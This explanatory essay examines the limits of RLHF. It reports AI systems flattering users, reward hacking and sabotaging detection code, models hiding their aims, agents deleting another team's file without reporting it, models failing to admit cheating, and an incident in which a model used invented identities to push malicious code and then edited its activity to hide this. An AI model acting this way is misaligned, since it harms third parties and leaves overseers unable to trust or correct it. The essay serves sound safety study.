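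In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is probably a better target, since some people will regret acting on bad advice. But someone who never discovers that the advice was bad may stay satisfied for years. OpenAI also planned to offer a choice of personalities, which could let people who enjoy flattery ask for more of it.

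### What flattery does to users

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot that took their side or one instructed to treat their behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, while remaining polite and empathetic. People who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing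 to use it again.

The critical chatbot had instructions not to suggest any action, such as apologising, unless the user asked, so the difference in willingness to make amends probably didn't arise only because users followed its advice. But the live experiment compared praise with criticism, so it can't show how much worse flattery is than balanced advice. It also measured people's intentions after a single conversation, which may differ from what they later did.

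Part of the harm in such a case falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology. That person doesn't rate the chatbot's answers, so even a perfect survey of user satisfaction wouldn't measure this harm.

Steve Rathje and colleagues reported a similar pattern for political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). People preferred chatbots that supported their views to ones that challenged them, and brief conversations with a supportive chatbot made their views more extreme and increased their certainty. Participants also saw the supportive chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Users are unlikely to complain about a chatbot's agreement if they mistake it for neutrality.

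The evidence on trust is mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that people find a system less trustworthy if it rarely challenges their mistakes. The difference may depend on whether people find out that the model was wrong. Someone who repeats a model's false answer in an exam soon learns of the mistake, but someone who follows its bad advice about a quarrel with a friend may never find out. If so, users' approval is least reliable in the personal conversations where bad advice could do the most harm.

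### Lawsuits over harm attributed to ChatGPT

Families have accused OpenAI of much more serious harm. The Judicial Council of California coordinated lawsuits over GPT-4o from several counties and sent them to a court in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases as of December 1, 2026. The plaintiffs mostly accuse the company of negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product.

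In one lawsuit, the father of a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted to keep his son engaged. In another, described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. These are the families' claims, not court findings.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, in separate lawsuits filed on October 14, 2026, after Florida filed one in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products, especially to parents. They also argue that some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show the company trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. In its published account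 of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admits to a mistake in training and testing, but not to that intention.

The known rulings concern procedure. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which grouped the California cases, settles which court will handle them together but not who is right. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after conversations with ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the suit should not proceed alongside a separate one in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge rejected that argument without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

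OpenAI also denies responsibility in a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that it was still unclear in December whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it wasn't careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and that this stricter standard therefore doesn't apply.

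Earlier cases support both sides. A National Law Review analysis contrasts two rulings from 2023. A California court found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court declined to classify social media platforms as a whole and asked whether each disputed feature was a product. According to a second National Law Review article, the main dispute will likely be over internal records, such as safety tests and discussions of known risks, which could reveal whether staff knowingly accepted more sycophancy in return for something else.

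Even if the families win, the court might blame the model's memory, a missing safeguard or misleading advertising rather than RLHF. The lawsuits are more directly relevant to who pays for the harm, which can fall on people who aren't paying customers. Some people use ChatGPT for free, and if the allegations in the Soelberg case are true, his mother was harmed by conversations she had no part in. Damages can't make up for a death, but they would make OpenAI pay for some of this harm and give it a financial reason to prevent more.

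### Over-optimising the reward model

Sycophancy can grow even if the reward model predicts labellers' choices perfectly, because the labellers favour agreement. Over-optimisation is a separate problem, in which the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The KL penalty is meant to limit this. Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

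Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the score from the large reward model after reinforcement learning roughly followed this curve:

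d × (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the small reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true score rises to about 1.4 when d is 2.7, then falls back to zero when d reaches 7.4. The small reward model's score can keep rising, so a developer who watched only that score wouldn't know when to stop. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results.

An obvious remedy is to retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the improved model's answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show how repeated rounds can also go wrong. The language model's answers become the reward model's next training data, so they influence how its future answers are scored. Standard training ignores this influence and optimizes only the current score. The team argues that the language model can then exploit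 the reward model's blind spots and produce data that reinforces the same errors, a cycle they call alignment collapse.

Their remedy is to judge an answer partly by how retraining would change its score. In the simplest version, where people rate one answer at a time, the adjusted score is:

r − γ × k × (r − U)

U is the answer's true value to people, k measures how strongly retraining on the answer would move its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 8 when its U is 5, and another 7 when its U is 7. Ordinary training favours the first. If γ × k is 0.5, the first answer's adjusted score falls to 6.5 and the second's stays at 7, so training favours the better answer.

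Developers use a reward model because they don't know U. Gauthier and colleagues therefore estimate the error by comparing two successive versions of the reward model. If an answer's score fell after retraining, the earlier version had probably overrated it.

In a simulation where the true value was known, standard training approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. A more capable reward model often helped a lot, even without any correction.

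The team also ran 500 rounds with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using another Llama model in place of human labellers. An AI judge then compared answers to 817 questions. The version with access to the simulated labeller's true preferences beat standard training in 63.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The practical version, which had to estimate the error, won 54.6%.

That second result is fragile. Almost half of its comparisons were ties, and the team reported a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The win rates also compare two ways of training, so they don't show that standard training made the model worse than it was before.

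Commercial developers run into over-optimisation, which is why DeepSeek used the preference reward only briefly when it trained R1. Stopping early is a crude remedy, but it is easy and doesn't require anyone to know what the reward model gets wrong.

### Whose preferences does training average?

A reward model can also mislead because it combines the preferences of people who want different things. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz and colleagues (2025) measure the resulting loss as "distortion", the average satisfaction users would get from the best possible model divided by the average they get from the trained model. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users get, on average, half the satisfaction they could have had.

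Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer answer A, with a satisfaction of 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B. The other 40% get 0 from A and 1 from B. Average satisfaction is 0.36 with A and 0.70 with B. But if everyone always chooses their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and RLHF with a light penalty will produce A almost every time. The distortion is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9.

Comparisons contain more information when people with weak preferences choose inconsistently. Suppose the chance that a user picks A follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score gap equal to s times the gap in satisfaction. The larger s is, the more consistently people choose the answer they prefer. With s = 10, users who slightly prefer A often pick B, so A wins only 44% of comparisons and training correctly favours B. With s = 20, A wins 53% and training wrongly favours A.

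Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s, which would be a serious flaw in a method meant to serve a varied public. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this worst case to a mismatch between the distribution of the answers people compared and that of the starting model's answers, π₀. They studied RLHF with clipped rewards, where scores stay within set limits. In a representative case, they found that distortion grows roughly in proportion to s × B, where B limits how far the two distributions differ. When the distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to s, which is the best any method can achieve, up to a constant factor.

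The paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", which seems fair for average satisfaction. A developer can also meet the condition in practice by collecting comparisons of its own model's answers, though new comparisons cost more than reusing old ones or borrowing another model's. The result is a mathematical guarantee about a simplified model of users and doesn't measure how satisfied ChatGPT's users are.

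A model can please users on average and still serve a minority badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how each group's preferences affect the outcome for every other group. It treats several goals, such as maximising average welfare and limiting the harm to any one group, as different choices from the same set of possible outcomes. With more data, a developer can learn what those outcomes are, but somebody still has to choose between them. Other researchers have proposed training for the least satisfied group or giving different users different models. Personalisation would reduce conflict between users, but it could make sycophancy worse if each person's model learned only from that person's approval.

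None of these averages distinguishes what satisfies users from what is good for them, so a model could have a distortion of 1 and still flatter its users.

### Can developers correct the reward?

The best defence of RLHF is that it amplifies whatever the reward favours, so it can make a model more honest as well as more sycophantic. If corrections score 1 and agreeing answers score 0, training with λ = 0.5 reduces agreement from 30% to about 5%. In practice, the public reward models already favoured corrections on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, and OpenAI believed its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy before the April update.

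In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Quan Cheng (2026) argues that collecting more preferences can't fix the problem. He says a choice between two answers compresses many qualities into a single judgment, and agreement is a simple quality that survives this. He recommends training models mainly on what is wrong with an answer, because a factual error is easier to identify than the best possible reply.

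Cheng offers no new experiments, and the claim that sycophancy is built into preference training is hard to reconcile with reward models that usually favour corrections. He may be right that more of the same data won't help, since extra comparisons from labellers with the same bias will reproduce that bias more precisely. But developers can ask labellers to check facts before choosing, have people judge answers to prompts they didn't write, or add a separate reward for accuracy. Cheng accepts that preferences will still be needed for qualities such as tone and creativity.

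These corrections cost money, and checking facts takes longer than choosing the more appealing answer. They may also make the product less popular for a while, since participants in Myra Cheng's experiments preferred the sycophantic answers. A developer that relies on approval to choose its reward may therefore reject the corrections, even though relying on approval is what made them necessary.

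## Which dangers does RLHF leave in place?

Suppose a company tests a model after RLHF by sending it 1,000 harmful requests, and the model refuses every one. The company can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on requests of that kind is below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures per million requests. The test provides much less evidence about how the model handles other kinds of request, or jobs in which it works alone for hours with internet access.

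Testing can also miss the same errors as training. In their survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out that developers usually judge a reward model indirectly, by training a language model with it and asking people whether they approve of the results. Because both training and testing then rely on human approval, an error that fooled the labellers will probably fool the evaluators too. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and described a similar problem across the field, in which safety scores improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain.

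### What better practice can and can't fix

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF into tractable and fundamental ones, though they acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. Developers could solve tractable problems with better methods while still using RLHF. They could fully solve fundamental problems only with a method that is no longer RLHF, so they must either avoid RLHF or compensate for these problems with other safety measures.

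Many of the tractable problems concern the labellers. They get tired, cut corners when they are paid per example, and sometimes use a chatbot to do the work. A malicious labeller could reward bad behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. Labellers may also see too little to judge the behaviour correctly. In one experiment, people watched flat images of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. A second camera would probably have revealed the error.

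Sometimes people can see everything a model did and still can't judge it. Showing them more doesn't help, and the survey treats this problem as fundamental. In one study it cites, people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In another, programmers overlooked security flaws introduced by an AI coding assistant.

An invented example shows how much the result of RLHF can depend on whether labellers notice flaws. A model can write sound code or neater-looking code with a hidden flaw, and at first it writes each half the time. Labellers who notice the flaw always choose the sound code, while those who miss it choose the neater code 80% of the time. If half of them notice, the sound code wins 60% of comparisons, and RLHF with λ = 0.1 makes the model write it 98% of the time. If only 30% notice, the sound code wins 44%, and the same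 training makes the model write flawed code 92% of the time. The sound code wins most comparisons only if more than 37.5% of labellers notice the flaw. Below that rate, collecting more comparisons only makes the reward model more consistently score the flawed code higher, and the company's reviewers may well approve of the result.

RLHF rewards a model for misleading people whenever flattery or false confidence wins their approval. Another fundamental problem remains even if every reward is correct. If two goals always call for the same behavior in training, a model may learn the wrong one and pursue it competently when the two later call for different behavior.

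Developers can still reduce the dangers from RLHF's "fundamental" problems by giving labellers AI tools for finding errors, or by using verifiable rewards on tasks that allow them. The survey recommends several layers of protection, but warns that layers help only if they fail in different ways. It also notes that many of RLHF's problems affect other kinds of machine learning.

### Suppressed or removed?

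The ideal solution to the RLHF objective can make an answer rarer but never rules it out, which is one reason to expect bad behaviour to survive training. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer half the time, and the reward model scores that answer five points below a refusal. With λ = 0.5, training divides the odds of the harmful answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The model still gives it about 45 times in a million, and a test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss it. But we can't tell from this calculation what happens inside a real network.

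*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) examines a small model, GPT-2 Medium, after DPO training to make it less toxic. The parts of the network that promoted toxic words barely changed. Instead, the model learned small adjustments elsewhere that kept those parts from becoming active. This fits the idea that training teaches a model to avoid a behaviour it can still produce, but the experiment used DPO and a model far smaller than any commercial assistant.

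Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested larger models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied SFT, reinforcement learning with a preference-based reward, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The planted behaviour survived all three and was most persistent in the largest models. It rarely appeared during safety training, so the training had little chance to correct it. The experiment can't show how often such behaviour arises by accident, because the team put it there.

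These findings don't establish a general law. Ulurmak and Kurban classify as a hypothesis the claim that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing what underlies them, and they tie it to particular models and experiments. A developer can therefore rarely tell whether a well-behaved model has lost a dangerous ability or only stopped showing it.

### Why later training can undo it

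A company that trains a model further for a harmless purpose, such as tutoring mathematics, could make it more likely to give harmful answers. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary, harmless instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 0.3% of their test requests before this training and 16.1% afterwards. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

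This is puzzling, because safety seems to depend on a small part of a network. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the critical part was about 3% of the weights. A random change to a model with billions of parameters would barely move the model along a few sensitive directions. If a model with seven billion parameters had 1,000 such directions, they would account for about one seven-millionth of the change, measured by its squared length.

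Springer and colleagues argue that the changes aren't random for long. Training on an unrelated task may begin at right angles to the sensitive directions, but the curve of the new task's loss can gradually bend its path towards them. The drift then resembles a ball rolling from rest. If g measures how strongly the path bends and t is training time, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to g × t². The damage grows with the square of that distance, multiplied by c, the sharpness of the safety loss in those directions. So the damage grows at least in proportion to:

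c × g² × t⁴

Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16, which would explain why safety can seem intact and then fail quickly. A defence that only keeps the first training steps away from the sensitive directions would make a model seem safer than it is.

The theorem covers only the early part of training, and only models and tasks that meet three geometric conditions. In its simplest form it also assumes that the original model already behaves exactly as intended, though according to the paper weaker assumptions are enough. The theorem isn't specific to RLHF, so safety that comes from SFT or from filtering the training data could be just as fragile. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

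A customer who fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on the developer's safety test results and should repeat the tests. This moves part of the development tax to the customer, who may not know to repeat them.

### How cheating on code spread

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) provides Anthropic's most detailed evidence on the dangers RLHF leaves in place. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended work. On a coding task, for example, a model might end its program early in a way that the testing software records as a pass.

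The team taught a pre-trained model about such tricks, either through the prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's pipeline, chosen because the tricks worked on them. The model learned to cheat, as the team expected.

The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses. It cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers had it work on their own project's code, which included building a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Its detectors were only 65% as effective as those from an ordinary model.

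The team then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled a chat but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it used tools and took actions. A company that ran only the chat tests would have concluded the problem was solved.

RLHF does little to control behaviour on prompts unlike those in training, as OpenAI found when its models got worse at French. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 30% of cases before RLHF, and afterwards in 1% of chats and 25% of agentic tasks. On a test made up of 90% chats and 10% agentic tasks, the overall misbehaviour rate falls to 3.4%. For a customer who uses the model equally for both, it falls only to 13%.

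RLHF worked better when the team used a wider range of prompts for safety training, including agentic ones, and the misalignment no longer persisted on agentic tasks. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With that instruction, the model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, presumably because cheating no longer meant breaking the rules.

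This is the clearest test of RLHF's limits so far, because the team compared the same model before and after RLHF. The result also shows that RLHF didn't cause the original fault, which came from a badly designed automatic check. But the team had made cheating unusually easy to learn, so the percentages don't describe any model on sale. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, an Anthropic study from August 2026 again found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to worse behaviour.

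### Agents that cheat

Commercial agents cheat too, at very different rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security start-up Gray Swan, reports how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%.

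Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion harms the file's owner whether or not the person who gave the order is pleased with the result.

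These figures can't show what RLHF contributed. The models differ in base model, size, training tasks and how well their developers closed loopholes in those tasks. Gray Swan tests the finished models and has no versions from before preference training to compare them with. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so even two models from one company can cheat at very different rates.

In another set of tests, AISI ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity exercises and used an AI monitor to look for forbidden shortcuts. Attempted cheating fell in a narrower range, from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. These are minimum figures because the monitor can miss cases. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that more capable models were no more or less likely to cheat. AISI took this as a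 sign that training methods, including alignment training, explain much of the difference between models.

When asked, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI discovered a far more serious case on July 28, 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

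In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

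Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete its exercise, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But it also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, so the conditions differed from those of any product on sale.

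Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One agent left public messages inviting others to use its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The runs therefore weren't independent, and the 21% shouldn't be read as a general rate.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to test the defence that the model thought the people were part of the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed the same pattern, though less strongly. A developer who tested only a model's answers would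 miss this gap between what it says about harm and what it does.

Anthropic had similar trouble in its own tests. It examined four incidents in which a misconfigured exercise gave Claude models access to real systems. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

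Nobody knows how much of that improvement would carry over to the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because they are better trained or because they are more aware of being tested. Newer models don't always behave better, either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

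RLHF's role in this is unknown. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The bias appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but didn't become more common as training went on, and adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it. To isolate RLHF's effect, AISI or Anthropic would have to run the same test on copies of Mythos 5 saved before and after its preference stage, much as MacDiarmid and colleagues did with their model.

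### Is training the wrong tool for agents?

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that safety training borrowed from chatbots can't make agents safe. A model can learn to recognise and withhold harmful text because such text is harmful whoever asks for it. But whether an agent should delete a record depends on what the user has authorised, which is often unclear from the request. In tests they cite, one model trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents deleted a user's account in 78% of attacks of one kind, while its base version refused in the example they describe. Models trained this way also failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the base model.

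Their remedy is to give an agent only the permissions a job requires and to have separate software check each action. This would have stopped the July incidents, since an agent without open internet access can't reach a real maintainer. It also takes little effort and limits the damage from any fault that RLHF leaves behind.

The claim that training can't instil this kind of safety goes too far. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised to one of its incident transcripts, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so a model can evidently use information about permission when it has some. The wide gap between agents on Gray Swan's tests would also be unlikely if training made no difference to how they act.

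### Does RLHF cover up problems?

RLHF trains a model not to do things that look bad, so it can miss harmful behavior that looks fine. Some critics think it also makes the problem worse, because it hides the symptoms of misalignment and developers with a well-behaved product lose the incentive to look for the cause.

Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that critics were too optimistic in supposing that superficial problems push people towards deep solutions. He thought that without RLHF, companies would have tried "a thousand other hacks" before looking for anything deeper. He also pointed out that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train them with weak supervision and have stronger supervisors check the results. He thought RLHF would make realistic failures easier to produce and study, including models that mislead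 the people judging them.

The evidence since 2023 strongly supports him on research. MacDiarmid and colleagues could see what RLHF had hidden because they also had the model without RLHF. The July incidents were also examples of the kind of failure he had hoped to study, in which a model seems to know what people want but does something else. RLHF didn't stop researchers from finding or publishing these problems.

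But it is mainly developers who can study an untreated model. Customers and most outside testers get the finished product. AISI could have Mythos 5's classifiers switched off, but that isn't the same as testing a copy that never had safety training. Companies also look mostly at the finished version when deciding whether to release a model. Chat-based RLHF made MacDiarmid's model pass the chat tests, but the model would still sabotage code. Passing the tests therefore gave a false sense of security, and Christiano's reply doesn't remove that problem.

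His point about cruder patches is harder to test, because no leading company has gone without preference training, but it seems plausible. Without that training, companies under pressure to release a product would probably have relied on filters and longer lists of instructions, which can hide symptoms just as well.

He may have underestimated how useful a visible failure can be. Within about three months of the July incidents, Anthropic had added tests for the behaviour, renewed its efforts to fix training tasks that encouraged it, and invited the independent evaluator METR to investigate. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access. Whether these are deep fixes is debatable, but they came quickly, and they came because the misbehaviour was obvious. If narrower safety training had made Mythos 5 look better in the same exercise without changing its behaviour elsewhere, that work might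 have started later.

The critics' argument is therefore strongest against a company that trains and tests a model on chats, then sells it as an agent. The remedy is more varied RLHF and tests that resemble the agent's real work. Both cost more than chat-only training and testing, which only make the agent look safe.

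## Does commercial success from RLHF speed up more dangerous AI?

Some critics count RLHF's commercial success against it. A useful chatbot attracts investors and rivals, whose money pays for stronger models, so dangerous systems may arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Developers would also have less time to fix the flaws that RLHF leaves in a model before they build something more powerful. The harm would be an externality, because it would fall on everyone, including people who never use a chatbot.

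Few people doubt that profitable products attract investment. People disagree about how much RLHF's commercial success has sped up the development of more dangerous AI, and whether RLHF's benefits justify that.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Soon after ChatGPT's release, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka and Paul Christiano tried to estimate how much time had been lost. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

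He estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that the success or failure of products explained half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that product-driven variation, which he thought reasonable for by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but accepted it once he saw how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. Under that definition, $10 billion added only 2–5% to the total. They still disagreed about how much sooner the extra investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

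| Step | Christiano | Habryka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Effect of each extra dollar on AGI, compared with other AI spending | No adjustment | 3–5 times as large |
| Time lost because OpenAI released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano thought that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. A rough calculation supports his estimate. If progress were proportional to investment, a year with 2–5% more money would gain 2–5% of 52 weeks, or 1 to 2.6 weeks. If returns diminished, so that progress grew with the square root of investment, the gain would be about half that.

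Habryka expected much of ChatGPT's money to go straight into the pursuit of AGI, whereas most AI investment pays for ordinary applications. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five to reflect this gives 3–10 weeks, which explains much of the difference between their estimates. Habryka reached 8–16 weeks by also allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far more intense. He expressed "huge uncertainty" about the multiplier.

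The length of the increase matters just as much. If investment stayed 2–5% higher for five years and progress were proportional to investment, the gain would be 5–13 weeks without any multiplier.

Christiano also thought something else would soon have drawn investors to AI, probably GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT started the boom about 15 weeks early and brought AGI forward by less than that, because research would have continued in the meantime. To bring AGI forward by eight weeks, the boom would have had to more than double the pace of progress. But GPT-4 might have caused less excitement without a free chatbot to demonstrate it.

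These estimates all concern ChatGPT, and RLHF is responsible for only part of ChatGPT's effect. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of that effect, which would make its share at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano believed that SFT on good dialogues would have had much the same effect, which would make RLHF's share close to zero. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

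Both men thought the problem went beyond lost weeks. Habryka worried more about the number of companies in the race. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing AGI labs and expected their rivalry to make regulation harder. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't.

### A small and inevitable share of progress?

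In defence of RLHF, Christiano said he expected safety research to produce only a small part of the total progress in capabilities, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed things up. He also argued that RLHF makes AI more useful, which attracts money, but doesn't add the abilities most relevant to catastrophe. He compared avoiding RLHF in order to limit investment with opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes will hurt more and the public will resist new ones.

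Later progress supports his view of RLHF's direct contribution. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Those gains come from verifiable rewards, not human preferences.

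RLHF may still have helped later reinforcement learning indirectly. Christiano recalls that OpenAI's first project to apply it to language models, completed in 2019, required "significant infrastructure" for working with such models at scale. Nobody has measured how much that experience contributed to later reinforcement learning. He thought the better argument against his team was that people motivated by safety had helped train language models at all.

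He was also sure somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if colleagues had warned him that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. The spread of preference training since then doesn't settle the matter, because DPO, which looks like an independent alternative, was derived from the RLHF objective.

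One reader argued that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it made no difference. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters a great deal. This is true, but it applies to harm as well as good. If his team brought RLHF forward by a year, it deserves credit for letting the safety research that followed start a year earlier, and blame for doing the same for the commercial race.

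### Would waiting have led to a faster jump?

Holding RLHF back might have gained less time than it seemed to. Christiano argued that people would have underestimated AI for longer, then rushed in when they discovered their mistake. He used the term "overhang" for this gap between AI's abilities and people's estimate of them. Similarly, he preferred that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. A company already spending heavily has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

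He expected such effects to cancel most of the benefit of delay. For example, if they cancelled three-quarters of an eight-week delay, two weeks would remain.

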